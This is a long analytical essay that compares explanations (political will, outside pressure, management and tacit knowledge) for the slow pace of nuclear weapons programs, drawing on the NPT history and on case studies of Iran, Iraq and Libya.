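The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil facilities. A member that still wants a bomb must either divert material from inspected plants or build secret ones.

Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared and largely missed Iraq's secret program until 1991. The agency then gained wider powers, but only in states that consent to them. Allison and Herzog still think monitoring worked fairly well in the late Cold War.

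Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and pledged to restrain their exports. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the founders included nearly every state that could build nuclear weapons from scratch, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran the group together throughout the Cold War. Even so, seven of Kroenig's twelve recipients got their first sensitive nuclear assistance after 1975, three of them from Italy, Germany and France.

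Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, emphasizes how export controls delay nuclear programs. Her 2018 essay is subtitled "How the Global Control of Nuclear Exports Has Slowed Proliferation", and her 2019 article "Frustration and Delay" is about what she calls the secondary effects of controls on supply. Controls can slow a program even if some goods get through. A buyer whom one firm refuses must find another, pay more or learn to make the item at home. The delay gives intelligence agencies a chance to discover the program, and a new ruler who does not want it may come to power.

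Kemp's argument that export controls cannot stop a centrifuge program is compatible with Koch's emphasis on delay, since controls that fail to stop a program can still delay it by years. Controls may even help a program in the long run, because a state that has to make its own equipment ends up with people who know how to make it, and a later embargo cannot take away that skill.

In *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), Koch treats a program as a series of decisions to speed up or pull back. According to the Keck Center's *book launch* notice, a leader's view of the costs and benefits depends on advice from scientific and military experts at home and on international politics. Koch divides nuclear history into three periods, 1941–64, 1965–74, and 1975 onward, with outside constraints growing from one to the next. Of Hymans's seventeen projects, all seven begun in the first period succeeded, as did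 two of the five begun in the second and one of the five begun in the third, with Iran's unresolved. Although the success rate fell among projects begun before the suppliers organized, export controls could still be a cause, because four of the five projects begun in the middle period, all except South Korea's, did most of their work after 1975.

### States that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters countries from starting weapons programs, so counting only the programs on which governments imposed sanctions understates their effect. Laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s made the American threat credible. Leaders could now anticipate sanctions, and those whose countries depended on the United States for trade or protection tended not to start a program. The leaders who went ahead ran "insulated,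 inward-looking regimes", which sanctions seldom stopped. Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and with histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs.

Hymans's list fits the argument. Six of his projects began between 1970 and 1978, but only four began in the next thirty-three years. Those four belonged to North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which relied on the United States for protection. South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument less well because both began work before the late 1970s. They can illustrate what a protector can do about a program already under way, but Miller's main claim is about programs that never began and so left no history to study.

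If Miller is right, the low success rate after 1970 may mostly reflect which states were still trying. Isolated regimes are often the ones Hymans calls neopatrimonial. Outside pressure may have determined which states tried, and poor management may explain how long they took.

Gibbons (2021) credits the NPT with creating a strong norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. She says the governments that have defied it in recent decades (North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran) have also broken norms in several other areas of world politics.

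The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who focus on security, hold that proliferation depends on both willingness and opportunity, according to Allison and Herzog's summary. The two can conflict because a state with dangerous enemies has the strongest reason to want the bomb, but those enemies are also the most likely to attack before the bomb is ready. Such a state may badly want a weapon for decades and still move slowly, for fear of provoking an attack that would end the project.

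### Sprinting, hiding and sheltering

Fear of attack also affects how a state pursues nuclear weapons. Narang (2017) distinguishes four strategies in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* and develops them further in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*. Most of the examples below come from Switzer's (2024) review of that book, also titled *Seeking The Bomb*.

| Strategy | What the state does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
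| Sprinting | Builds a weapon openly, as fast as it can | Major powers, all of which now have nuclear weapons |
| Hiding | Builds in secret, hoping to reveal a finished weapon | South Africa, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds while a great power protects or tolerates it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hedging | Develops the ability to build a weapon but stops short | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland |

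States that hedge move slowly on purpose. Some face no urgent threat, and others have an ally with nuclear weapons and want insurance in case it abandons them. Sweden and Switzerland faced the Soviet Union without a formal ally, and according to Switzer, their leaders held back because they could not agree on whether a bomb would make their countries safer. An outsider who mistook hedging for a dedicated weapons project would wrongly conclude that the engineers were failing.

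Secrecy delays a program in other ways besides slowing purchasing and recruitment. Managers have to limit who knows what, so people working on related problems may never meet. If tacit knowledge passes mainly through contact, these limits block the main way staff acquire it. A hidden program also has to keep its plants inconspicuous, and discovery can stop the work altogether.

Switzer reports that ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and that only South Africa succeeded. All three sheltered states succeeded, but by Hymans's dates each took at least 15 years, while South Africa took 5. Narang's categories therefore seem better at predicting which states will finish than how long they will take.

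Narang's categories also depend partly on hindsight. Switzer thinks Washington could have stopped Pakistan but chose not to because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. If it had, Pakistan might now be classed as a hider that failed. Switzer also finds the reasoning circular in places, since Narang starts with states that want the bomb because of hostile neighbors and then asks whether they face a serious threat. He considers the theory a useful guide to cases but not one that could be tested statistically.

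### Iran before and after 2003

Hymans dates Iran's project to 1985. Forty years later, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran could enrich uranium on a large scale but had no known weapon.

Part of the delay was probably deliberate. Iranian dissidents exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and American troops invaded neighboring Iraq the next spring. In 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued afterward but had no credible indications of any after 2009. Iran denies that it ever sought a weapon.

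In Narang's terms, this looks like a move from hiding to hedging. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that most states with the technology to make fissile material have delayed or given up building a weapon, and he studies how they bargain with that technology. Iran bargained this way in 2015, when it accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. It expanded enrichment again after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

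The 2003 halt changes how Iran should count in Hymans's record. If Iran gave up a dedicated project that year, the project failed after 18 years, and the years since then are not evidence of technical difficulty. But the halt cannot explain why Iran had no bomb by 2003, when Pakistan, also a poor country under export controls, got one in the same amount of time. Supporters of the pressure view can point to Iran's long war with Iraq and the reluctance of foreign suppliers, while supporters of Hymans can point to Iranian officials' preference for loyalty over competence.

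In 2013 Hymans also suggested, on what he called circumstantial evidence, that Iran's best scientists and engineers had probably been reluctant to commit themselves to "providing a bomb for the ayatollahs". If so, the leaders may have wanted a weapon more than their staff did. But outsiders would see the same slow progress if the leaders themselves were hesitating.

Sabotage complicates the record further. The Stuxnet computer worm, which investigators widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Careless assembly had destroyed others, so it is hard to tell from the number of broken machines how many were lost to sabotage and how many to inexperience.

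### What the killings show about knowledge

Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers between 2010 and 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons effort, died in an ambush in 2020. Iran blamed Israel for all of these deaths. Israel killed several more nuclear scientists during its attacks on Iran in June 2025.

Killing scientists to slow a program makes sense only if they know things that their colleagues and files cannot replace. This assumption is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's view of tacit knowledge. In Iran, however, the killings had little visible effect on enrichment, which reached much higher levels in the early 2020s than before the first one. By then Iran had trained a large workforce, so the skill no longer depended on a few people.

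Enrichment is a poor guide to weaponization, though. Allison and Herzog point out that weaponization can take place in small laboratories and is hard to observe, so outsiders might not notice a setback. If Iran did stop most weaponization work in 2003, few younger people would have practiced it since. The deaths of veterans in 2020 and 2025 could then matter more than they would in an active program, which would have been training successors.

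Kimball and Davenport (2024) wrote in *Further Escalation in the Middle East*, published by the Arms Control Association, that Iran already knew how to build a nuclear explosive and that this knowledge "cannot be bombed away". That is surely true of explicit knowledge, but it is less certain for the practical judgment of a team that had not worked together on a weapon for twenty years.

Killings can also draw new people into a nuclear program. Hymans cites reports that after the chemical engineer Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan was killed in 2012, many students at Iran's leading universities switched to nuclear physics and engineering. Students cannot immediately replace experienced staff, but over a decade a program might gain more from them than it had lost. Hymans expected the bombing of Natanz to have the same effect on a larger scale. Kimball and Davenport also warned that strikes could push Iran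 to build a weapon.

### Hymans's reply

Hymans accepts that intentions explain why so few states have the bomb. He argued in an earlier book that most leaders who could order one shy away from the decision. But he denies that weak intentions explain the slow progress of states that did decide to build one. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he calls that objection "more or less beside the point."

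Hymans also denies that a project needs constant enthusiasm from political leaders. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided on a French bomb in December 1954, and several of his successors tried to bury the decision. France still tested one in February 1960, little more than five years later. The work evidently went on while politicians wavered, which supports Hymans's view of professional autonomy. But France had strong industry and faced no sanctions, and a program that must be hidden may need more protection from its ruler than the French one did.

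Hymans argues that the timing is wrong for the NPT to explain the slowdown, which was already evident in the 1970s and 1980s, while safeguards, inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. He makes the same objection to the idea that American threats of preventive war slowed later programs, since the United States became freer to make such threats after the Cold War, when the slowdown was already under way. This is persuasive about inspections but less so about pressure in general, since Miller's sanctions and the suppliers' cooperation date from the 1970s, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

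The timing argument also needs care because a slowdown is visible only after some years. Nobody could tell in 1975 that a project begun in 1972 would be slow. By the time Pakistan and Libya had each taken longer than France or China, they had spent years under the new export controls.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The length of a program cannot settle the dispute on its own, because a ruler's fear, blocked purchases and poor laboratory management all cause delay. Evidence from inside the programs would be more useful.

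| Observation | If will or pressure set the pace | If management or skill did |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of slow periods | They follow a ruler's order to stop, a foreign threat or a blocked purchase | They continue while the ruler keeps asking for results and paying for them |
| Foreign equipment | It is late, incomplete or never arrives | It arrives, and the staff cannot make it work |
| Relief from sanctions or threats | Work speeds up soon afterward | Work stays slow |
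| Two states under similar pressure | They progress at similar speeds | The better-managed one finishes much sooner |
| A ruler changes the managers but not the goal | The pace hardly changes | The pace changes within a few years |

South Africa is a problem for the view that outside pressure sets the pace, because it had foreign enemies, worked in secret and still finished quickly. Iran could provide the clearest evidence on political will. If its leaders gave an unmistakable order to build a weapon while the staff and materials were still available, finishing within a year or two would suggest that hesitation had caused much of the earlier delay. If the work took a decade, Hymans's explanation would look stronger, provided that bombing and sabotage had not caused the new delay. Scholars would have to know when the leaders gave the order, and a government hiding a program has a strong reason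 to conceal that date.

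## Iraq: mismanagement, missing skill or war

Iraq replaced the head of its nuclear program midway, lost a reactor to a foreign attack and then lost a war, so supporters of every explanation can find evidence there. But these events overlapped with one another, an eight-year war against Iran and a large rise in spending, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Civil beginnings

Iraq founded an atomic energy commission in 1956. The Soviet Union supplied its first research reactor, which started up at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, in 1967. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the mid-1970s Saddam Hussein, then second in power only to the president, chaired the commission. As oil revenue rose, Iraq bought laboratories from Italy and a larger research reactor, Osirak, from France.

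The commission also attracted Iraqis who had trained abroad. Jeremy Bernstein, in his review of *Unclear Physics* for The New York Review of Books, writes that Jafar Dhia Jafar came from an important Iraqi family, studied at the University of Birmingham and went home only after the university refused him a faculty post. He became one of the program's directors. When the regime arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, another leading scientist, for supposedly deviating from Baath Party doctrine, Jafar tried to defend him and was put under house arrest. Shahristani stayed in prison until he escaped in 1991.

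### The 1981 strike

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor before it had begun operating. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, and many people still credit the attack with delaying an Iraqi bomb by years. Hymans calls this belief the "Osiraq myth".

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the attack on Osirak prompted Saddam to start a secret weapons program but also forced his scientists onto a harder and slower technical route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam then committed ten times as many scientists and as much money to the work at Tuwaitha. The article cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who calls such cases a "preventive war paradox", in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

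Bernstein thinks the raid on Osirak was essentially pointless. He argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and that the IAEA was there to take charge of the fuel. France could also have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. However, inspections protected the fuel only as long as Iraq respected them, and in 1990 Iraqi leaders ordered their staff to seize reactor fuel that was under inspection. If Osirak had operated for a decade, there might have been more fuel to seize.

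The value of the strike therefore depends on what Saddam would have done without it. He had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him a reason to want the bomb whether or not Israel attacked. If he would have ordered a bomb within a few years anyway, the strike probably gained time by closing off an easier route. The sudden increase in staff and money suggests that the attack changed his mind, or at least his priorities, but the timing alone does not prove it.

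The attack clearly made the program more secret. Iraq built its new plants outside the inspection system. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may stop a program temporarily but can push it into secrecy and create a false sense of security.

### Jafar's secret effort

Saddam released Jafar from detention in September 1981 and put him in charge of secret uranium enrichment. Iraq hid much of the work behind the code name Petrochemical Project 3 and divided it into groups, one of which handled weaponization. Some of the separation between groups that Kampani blames on Jafar's management was probably unavoidable in a secret program.

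The arrests weaken Kampani's claim that Saddam left the scientists alone until 1987. Jafar came to the job straight from detention, while the colleague he had defended was still in prison, so even without daily interference he knew what could happen if he displeased the regime. This supports Hymans's reply in McAllister and colleagues that Saddam kept the scientists under constant threat.

Fear does not explain everything that went wrong. The scientists had the money and national pride that Hymans thinks a project needs, and Jafar had considerable control over technical choices. But Britain and France each took about six years with far stronger industries, so Iraq's lack of a result after six years, in 1987, is weaker evidence against Hymans than Kampani suggests.

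Kampani also notes that the scientists had promised Saddam much more than they had achieved by then. Nobody could easily admit to him that the estimates had been wrong.

### Hussein Kamel's deadlines

Hussein Kamel, who already ran much of Iraq's arms industry, took control of the nuclear program in 1987. Bernstein says he had no technical competence and constantly announced absurd deadlines, which the scientists met by giving him reports he could not understand. In 1988 the leadership began preparing for weaponization because it expected Iraq's own plants to deliver enriched uranium within a few years. The first design was too heavy for Iraq's missiles, so the designers had to start reducing its weight before they had any material to put in it.

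Kamel backed a second team, led by the engineer Mahdi Obeidi, which worked on gas centrifuges at a separate site. Jafar's team had concentrated on a different enrichment method, and the two teams competed for skilled staff and for Kamel's favor. The second method gave the program a fallback if the first failed, but it split the program's few engineers.

According to the Associated Press (2003), Imad Khadduri, a senior scientist in the program, was copying Jafar's top-secret documents onto an optical disc in 1991 when he found a 1990 report to Saddam that he calls a "blatant exaggeration". Its wording could have convinced a reader that Iraq had produced a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium, when Iraq had produced a couple of grams. Even a couple of kilograms would have been far too little for a bomb.

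Khadduri told the story in a book he self-published to refute the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, so he had a reason to make the program look feeble. But the inspectors' findings support him on the amount. The exaggeration also shows how a ruler's constant demands for results can leave him knowing less, since the people who could have corrected the report either depended on the program or feared him.

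Accounts of Kamel also need caution because he was a convenient man to blame. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and was killed soon after returning to Iraq in 1996. The Iraqi government later maintained that he had taken actions related to the program after the war without its knowledge. After 2003, American interrogators found that detained officials tended to blame people who were dead or out of reach. Kamel may still have been as harmful as Hymans believes.

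### Foreign specialists

Obeidi's team made much of its early progress with outside help. Private German specialists with experience in the European enrichment industry supplied documents, parts and advice in the late 1980s. A German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. By 1990 the team had built and tested prototypes but had no working plant.

This was a quick start for a group that had only recently taken up centrifuges. Iraq then had the larger job of making the machines in quantity and keeping them running, which a few part-time advisers could not do for it. The war stopped the work before anyone could tell whether Iraqi engineers would have succeeded.

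Foreign recruits had also been in danger. In 1980 an unknown killer murdered Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel.

A. Q. Khan also offered Iraq his services. Bernstein says the Iraqis turned him down because they distrusted him and did not plan to use centrifuges. The second reason is wrong, since the IAEA found a centrifuge program, but the distrust is consistent with Iraq's claim that it followed up no offers beyond the centrifuge help it had declared. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 summary of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors remained unsure how much outside help Iraq had received.

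### The crash effort and the inspectors

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq could expect a war within months, and its own plants were far from producing enough material for a bomb. Kamel ordered a crash effort to build one weapon by the spring of 1991, using enriched uranium from the reactor fuel under inspection. Coalition bombing began in January 1991 and stopped most of the work. Bernstein notes that the IAEA removed the uranium after the war and that Iraq had diverted none of it.

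The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear assets and let inspectors in, but Iraq left most of the program out of its first declaration. According to FAS, staff had buried the equipment for Jafar's enrichment method, dug it up and moved it from site to site in convoys. When inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by the back entrance of a military camp, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

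In September and October 1991 the inspectors seized a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials forcibly took most of it back for about six hours and, as they later admitted, removed the papers on weaponization. But the papers they missed proved that Al Atheer, which Iraq had described as a materials production center, was meant for nuclear weapons. Iraq released much more about centrifuges and weapon design after Kamel defected in 1995.

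The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon 2002) reports the same conclusion. The agency's inspectors blew up more than 50,000 square meters of buildings. In a January 2003 report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA said it had dismantled Iraq's nuclear program by the time it withdrew from the country in December 1998.

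The 1981 and 1991 attacks had very different results, and the bombing explains only part of the difference. In 1981 Israel destroyed one building, and Iraq kept its staff, its money and its freedom to start again in secret. In 1991 military defeat gave inspectors access to the plants and documents, while sanctions restricted what Iraq could buy to rebuild.

### How close Iraq came

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree on most of the facts, including that the program was inefficient, but they interpret the evidence differently. Hymans denies that Iraq was ever close to a bomb, while Braut-Hegghammer writes in the CISAC extract that it "came dangerously close to a major breakthrough".

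| Evidence | For "never close" | For "almost succeeded" |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Iraq had produced only a few grams after nine years | It had built industrial sites that could have produced more |
| Enrichment teams | Jafar's method was yielding little, and Obeidi's team had only prototypes | Iraq had two routes, and the newer one was advancing quickly |
| Weapon design | The first design was too heavy, and Iraq had nothing to put in it | Staff had built a site for weapons work and were revising the design |
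| Crash effort | Leaders turned to reactor fuel because their own plants had failed to deliver | Some inspectors thought the effort could have produced a nuclear explosive |
| Scientists' accounts | One Baghdad University dean compared the effort to building sand castles | Braut-Hegghammer's Iraqi sources describe progress by the late 1980s |

The scientists' accounts are the least reliable evidence because their incentives changed. In 1990 they gained by telling Saddam that the bomb was near. In 2003, under occupation and with American officials looking for weapons, they had good reason to say that the program had always been hopeless. The physical evidence is more reliable and supports Hymans's account of what Iraq had achieved by 1991, but it cannot show how the new plants would have performed given a few more years.

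The two sides are closer on timing than their language suggests. Khadduri, who calls the program a mirage, thinks that even without war and inspections Iraq would have needed several years at best. Braut-Hegghammer estimates the mid-1990s, also several years after 1991. Much of the dispute is about whether a few years away counts as close. The rest is about whether Kamel's program would have kept improving, and Hymans has little reason to trust forecasts that assume it would.

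If Braut-Hegghammer is right and Iraq had finished in 1995, the project would have taken 13 years from Hymans's start date, still longer than six of the seven projects begun before 1970. Hymans's ten later projects would include four successes, with an average length of a little over 16 years. His main finding that later programs were slow would still hold, but Iraq would count as a slow success instead of a failure.

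The change of managers in 1987 does not settle their disagreement about Kamel's effect on the program. The German specialists arrived in the same years, and Iraq was building larger plants whose foundations Jafar's team had laid, so progress under Kamel could have happened in spite of him. The evidence shows that he misjudged what his scientists could do and when, but it is too weak to show that a better manager would have had a bomb by 1991.

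The 1991 Gulf War is the most direct reason why Iraq has no nuclear weapons. Weak industry, poor supervision and technical dead ends explain why it had so little finished when the war came. Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait is part of both explanations, since a ruler who had put the bomb first would probably have waited until it was ready.

### Missiles and chemical weapons

Kampani argues against Hymans that Iraq did better with missiles and chemical weapons than with nuclear weapons. The 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, suggests why. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Soviet Union supplied Iraq with 819 Scud-B missiles and the ground equipment for them. Iraqi engineers then modified some of the missiles to fly farther. This took skill, but they were altering a finished product from an experienced manufacturer.

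Iraq did less well when it could not buy what it needed. It failed to buy longer-range missiles abroad to replace its stock, so it had to develop its own. After 1998 it drew up plans for three longer-range ballistic missiles. None reached production before the 2003 invasion, though Iraq had little time and was still under sanctions.

Chemical weapons also demanded less of Iraq's industry, because the country could draw on its ordinary chemical plants. The survey group credits Iraq with simple solutions to weaponization problems. A crude chemical weapon could be useful against Iranian troops, whereas a nuclear program that had solved most of its problems still had no weapon.

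Kampani is therefore right that neopatrimonial rule did not ruin every complicated military project in Iraq. But projects that started from imported missiles or an existing chemical industry do not show that it left the nuclear program unharmed.

### The decay of expertise after 1991

Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991 but wanted to keep its experts. From around 1992, the government moved many of them to related jobs in the state arms industry. Inspectors still saw them as an asset in 1998, when the FAS summary described a "considerable intellectual resource" of highly experienced people. In 2004, the survey group concluded that this intellectual capital had decayed. Both judgments can be true, because people can keep their education and memories of a project while losing the ability to carry it out together.

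Former officials and scientists described the decline in interviews. A former scientist at the atomic energy commission told the Iraq Survey Group that many colleagues left in 1999 because conditions were so poor. Saddam raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. In 2000 he began asking after the veterans of Petrochemical Project 3 who worked in the arms industry, calling them "my people". In 2001 or 2002 he ordered the commission to keep its nuclear scientists together so they could pool their skills. By then, according to one scientist, machines in a workshop at Tuwaitha had stopped working properly.

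Saddam's order suggests that he had come to see expertise as something a team holds. Sabah Abdul Noor, a former bomb designer, made the same point to the Associated Press. He said that the scientists were "totally scattered" after 1991 and that "to do a project, you have to be together."

In 2003 Iraq still had a good deal of explicit knowledge and people who had once used it, but no functioning program in which they could practice the work. Khadduri had copied many of Jafar's papers onto his disc, and the survey group found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology in the hope of resuming work. Obeidi had buried his in his garden.

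The United Nations let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, so the government could legally employ missile engineers and maintain much of their industry. By 2002 the engineers had delivered two new types of missile to the military. The nuclear scientists, by contrast, had no permitted weapons work to maintain their skills. Sanctions and shortages of money hurt both groups, but the difference supports the view that tacit knowledge depends on continued practice. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, attributed the nuclear decline to sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. His explanation is similar, since sanctions and inspections kept the scientists from practicing.

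Nobody measured the loss of skills directly. The survey group relied heavily on interviews with people who feared prosecution and had reason to appear harmless. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reports the group's 2005 finding that the pool of worrying weapons personnel, including chemical and biological specialists, was small, shrinking and losing its skills. American programs that sought other work for these people had identified 400 to 500 of them. The group had no reports that any government had recruited one, but it warned that one or two people with the right skills could still make a significant difference to a weapons program elsewhere.

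The inspectors also had trouble keeping experienced people. When they returned in November 2002, staff turnover had left the head of the IAEA's Iraq office as almost the only senior person remaining from the 1994–98 inspections. The IAEA Bulletin attributes the success of their return partly to a lesson from 1994, that information should be limited to those who need to know it only if it is sensitive.

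## Libya: equipment and plans bought without the people to use them

Libya's program ended in December 2003 with large quantities of equipment and few people who could use it, whereas Iraq's had experienced scientists and little finished equipment when it stopped in 1991. Over three decades the Libyan government tried to buy a finished bomb, then a nuclear industry, and finally a complete enrichment plant. As far as inspectors could tell, it never enriched any uranium.

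### From a bomb to an industry

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in September 1969. In 1970 his deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, asked China to sell Libya nuclear weapons, and Libya reportedly approached India as well, according to Braut-Hegghammer's chapter in Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013). Hymans dates the weapons project from 1970. Libya told inspectors that the nuclear program it set up in 1973 was peaceful and admitted a military aim only from the mid-1980s, according to the IAEA's final report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). By that account the weapons project lasted about 18 years instead of Hymans's 33. But the request to China suggests that Gaddafi wanted nuclear weapons from the start, and Libya had an obvious reason to present its early purchases as civil trade.

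Many of those purchases had civil uses. The Soviet Union agreed in 1977 to build a research center with a small reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, and the reactor began operating in 1981. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, although it had no plant that could prepare the material for enrichment. It also discussed buying two Soviet power reactors but never bought them. According to the Washington Institute, Libya supplied Pakistan's nuclear program with money and uranium concentrate in the 1970s. Braut-Hegghammer found that Libya got little in return beyond some training for its staff.

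Libya put much less effort into training its own people. Egyptian scientists who worked at Tajura in the 1970s recalled having to persuade the regime to send students abroad. The students who came back were capable and understood what a weapons project would require, but they were too few to run one. The Washington Institute reports that Libya sent hundreds of graduate students abroad. If so, most of them never joined the program.

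### The "stateless state"

In 1973 Gaddafi declared a cultural revolution, and committees of his supporters took over government offices and universities. By the end of the decade he had dismantled most of the country's institutions to create what Braut-Hegghammer calls a "stateless state" (CISAC extract). The nuclear program had to recruit, buy and plan in these conditions.

Her article in War on the Rocks describes the result. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. Egyptian staff went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better terms. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Some laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it, while other equipment stayed in its packaging because the staff feared the unsteady power supply would damage it. Sand clogged the reactor's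 cooling pipes.

The CIA's *The Libyan Nuclear Program* (1985) supports her account. It blamed the program's problems on "poor leadership", a lack of coherent planning and a shortage of trained people, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Libya could build a nuclear weapon within ten years. A Soviet-era paper by the Italian institute IAI questioned whether Libya belonged among the proliferators at all, because its ability to build a bomb fell so far short of its wish for one.

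Inspectors later saw signs of the same disorder. Libya repeatedly changed which government body ran the program between 1986 and 2003, and its officials said they lost many records in these reorganizations. That explanation was convenient, but it fits the rest of the evidence. IAEA inspectors visited two universities in 2004 and found only one department with a laboratory that would have been of some use to weapons research.

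### What Khan offered and Libya bought

A. Q. Khan has admitted that his main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. Egypt and Syria reportedly turned him down, as Iraq did. The know-how for Libya's orders came from a single source, while intermediaries arranged manufacturing and shipping through thirteen countries.

In January 1984, Khan described centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official and offered to sell it. The official concluded that Libya lacked the people to use it and declined. Libya instead relied on a foreign expert, who worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until about 1992, but they never produced a working centrifuge. Libya at first left its early contacts with Khan out of the history it gave the IAEA, and supplied details after members of Khan's network revealed them in 2007.

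In January 1991 Khan's network delivered drawings and some components under a new agreement. Libya appointed a scientific committee to evaluate the drawings, and Libyan officials came to feel they had overpaid. In 1992 the United Nations imposed sanctions because Libya refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Much of the remaining equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took some. Kroenig dates foreign help to Libya from 1997, so he misses this delivery.

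Libya revived the program in 1995 and began receiving centrifuges two years later. Its largest order, which was also the network's largest deal by far, was for 10,000 machines of a more advanced type, with everything needed to run them. Braut-Hegghammer puts the price at between $100 million and $200 million and describes the plant as essentially ready-made, able to produce enough enriched uranium for several weapons a year.

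### What inspectors found

The table draws on the IAEA's final report and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004).

| Purchase | What arrived | What Libya installed | What its staff achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to process uranium before enrichment | Most of the plant, without instructions; one essential section never came | Staff put it together from 1998 and later moved it | Tests without uranium |
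| First type of centrifuge | 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Three small groups of machines, all unfinished in April 2002 | Successful tests of single machines |
| Advanced type of centrifuge | Two sample machines in 2000; large quantities of parts from December 2002, without some essential ones | Nothing | Nothing; most parts were still in their boxes in January 2004 |
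| Weapon documents | Papers on design and manufacture, in late 2001 or early 2002 | – | No study of the papers, according to Libya |

The IAEA's reports give different dates for the processing plant's arrival. The final report gives 1986, while *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) dates most of the deliveries to 1994. Even if the later date is correct, the plant sat in storage for about four years before anyone assembled it.

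Libya paid foreign experts to teach its staff supporting skills such as welding and quality control, at locations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The most important training would have been practice in assembling and running centrifuges, but by Libya's account its staff received none. They had full sets of drawings with assembly and test manuals on computer discs, which gave them a good deal of explicit knowledge but very little of the tacit knowledge needed to apply it.

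Libyan officials said they had neither acted on the weapon documents nor checked whether they were credible. The IAEA called this surprising, given how much effort the country was putting into enrichment. The organization responsible for nuclear weapons also said it had no dealings with the organization responsible for missiles. After visiting military institutes, workshops and universities, the IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor manufacture the components of a nuclear weapon, and found no sign that anyone had tried.

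The evidence is stronger for the purchases after 1995 than for the 1980s. The IAEA could check Libya's statements about the later purchases against equipment, payments and shipping papers, and it called them "consistent" with its findings. For the 1980s it used the weaker phrase "not inconsistent", meaning it had no credible evidence against Libya's account but too little to confirm it. Libya's explanation for refusing Khan in 1984 therefore depends on what its officials said more than twenty years later, although the CIA's 1985 assessment makes the explanation believable.

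### Three customers of the same seller

| Customer | Known deals with Khan from | What else it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Many engineers and an older civil nuclear program | Enriched uranium by 2006, later on a large scale; no known weapon |
| Libya | 1991 | A research reactor and a few trained people | No enriched uranium |
| North Korea | By 1997 | Its own reactor and plutonium plant | A test in 2006; an enrichment plant that American visitors saw in 2010 |

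Libya, Iran and North Korea all dealt with Khan and had to work around export controls, so neither factor easily explains their different results. The IAEA found that the centrifuge drawings in Libya shared features with the designs and parts its inspectors saw in Iran, so better plans cannot easily explain why Iran got further than Libya. North Korea is less useful for this comparison because its first weapons used plutonium that it produced in its own reactor without Khan's help.

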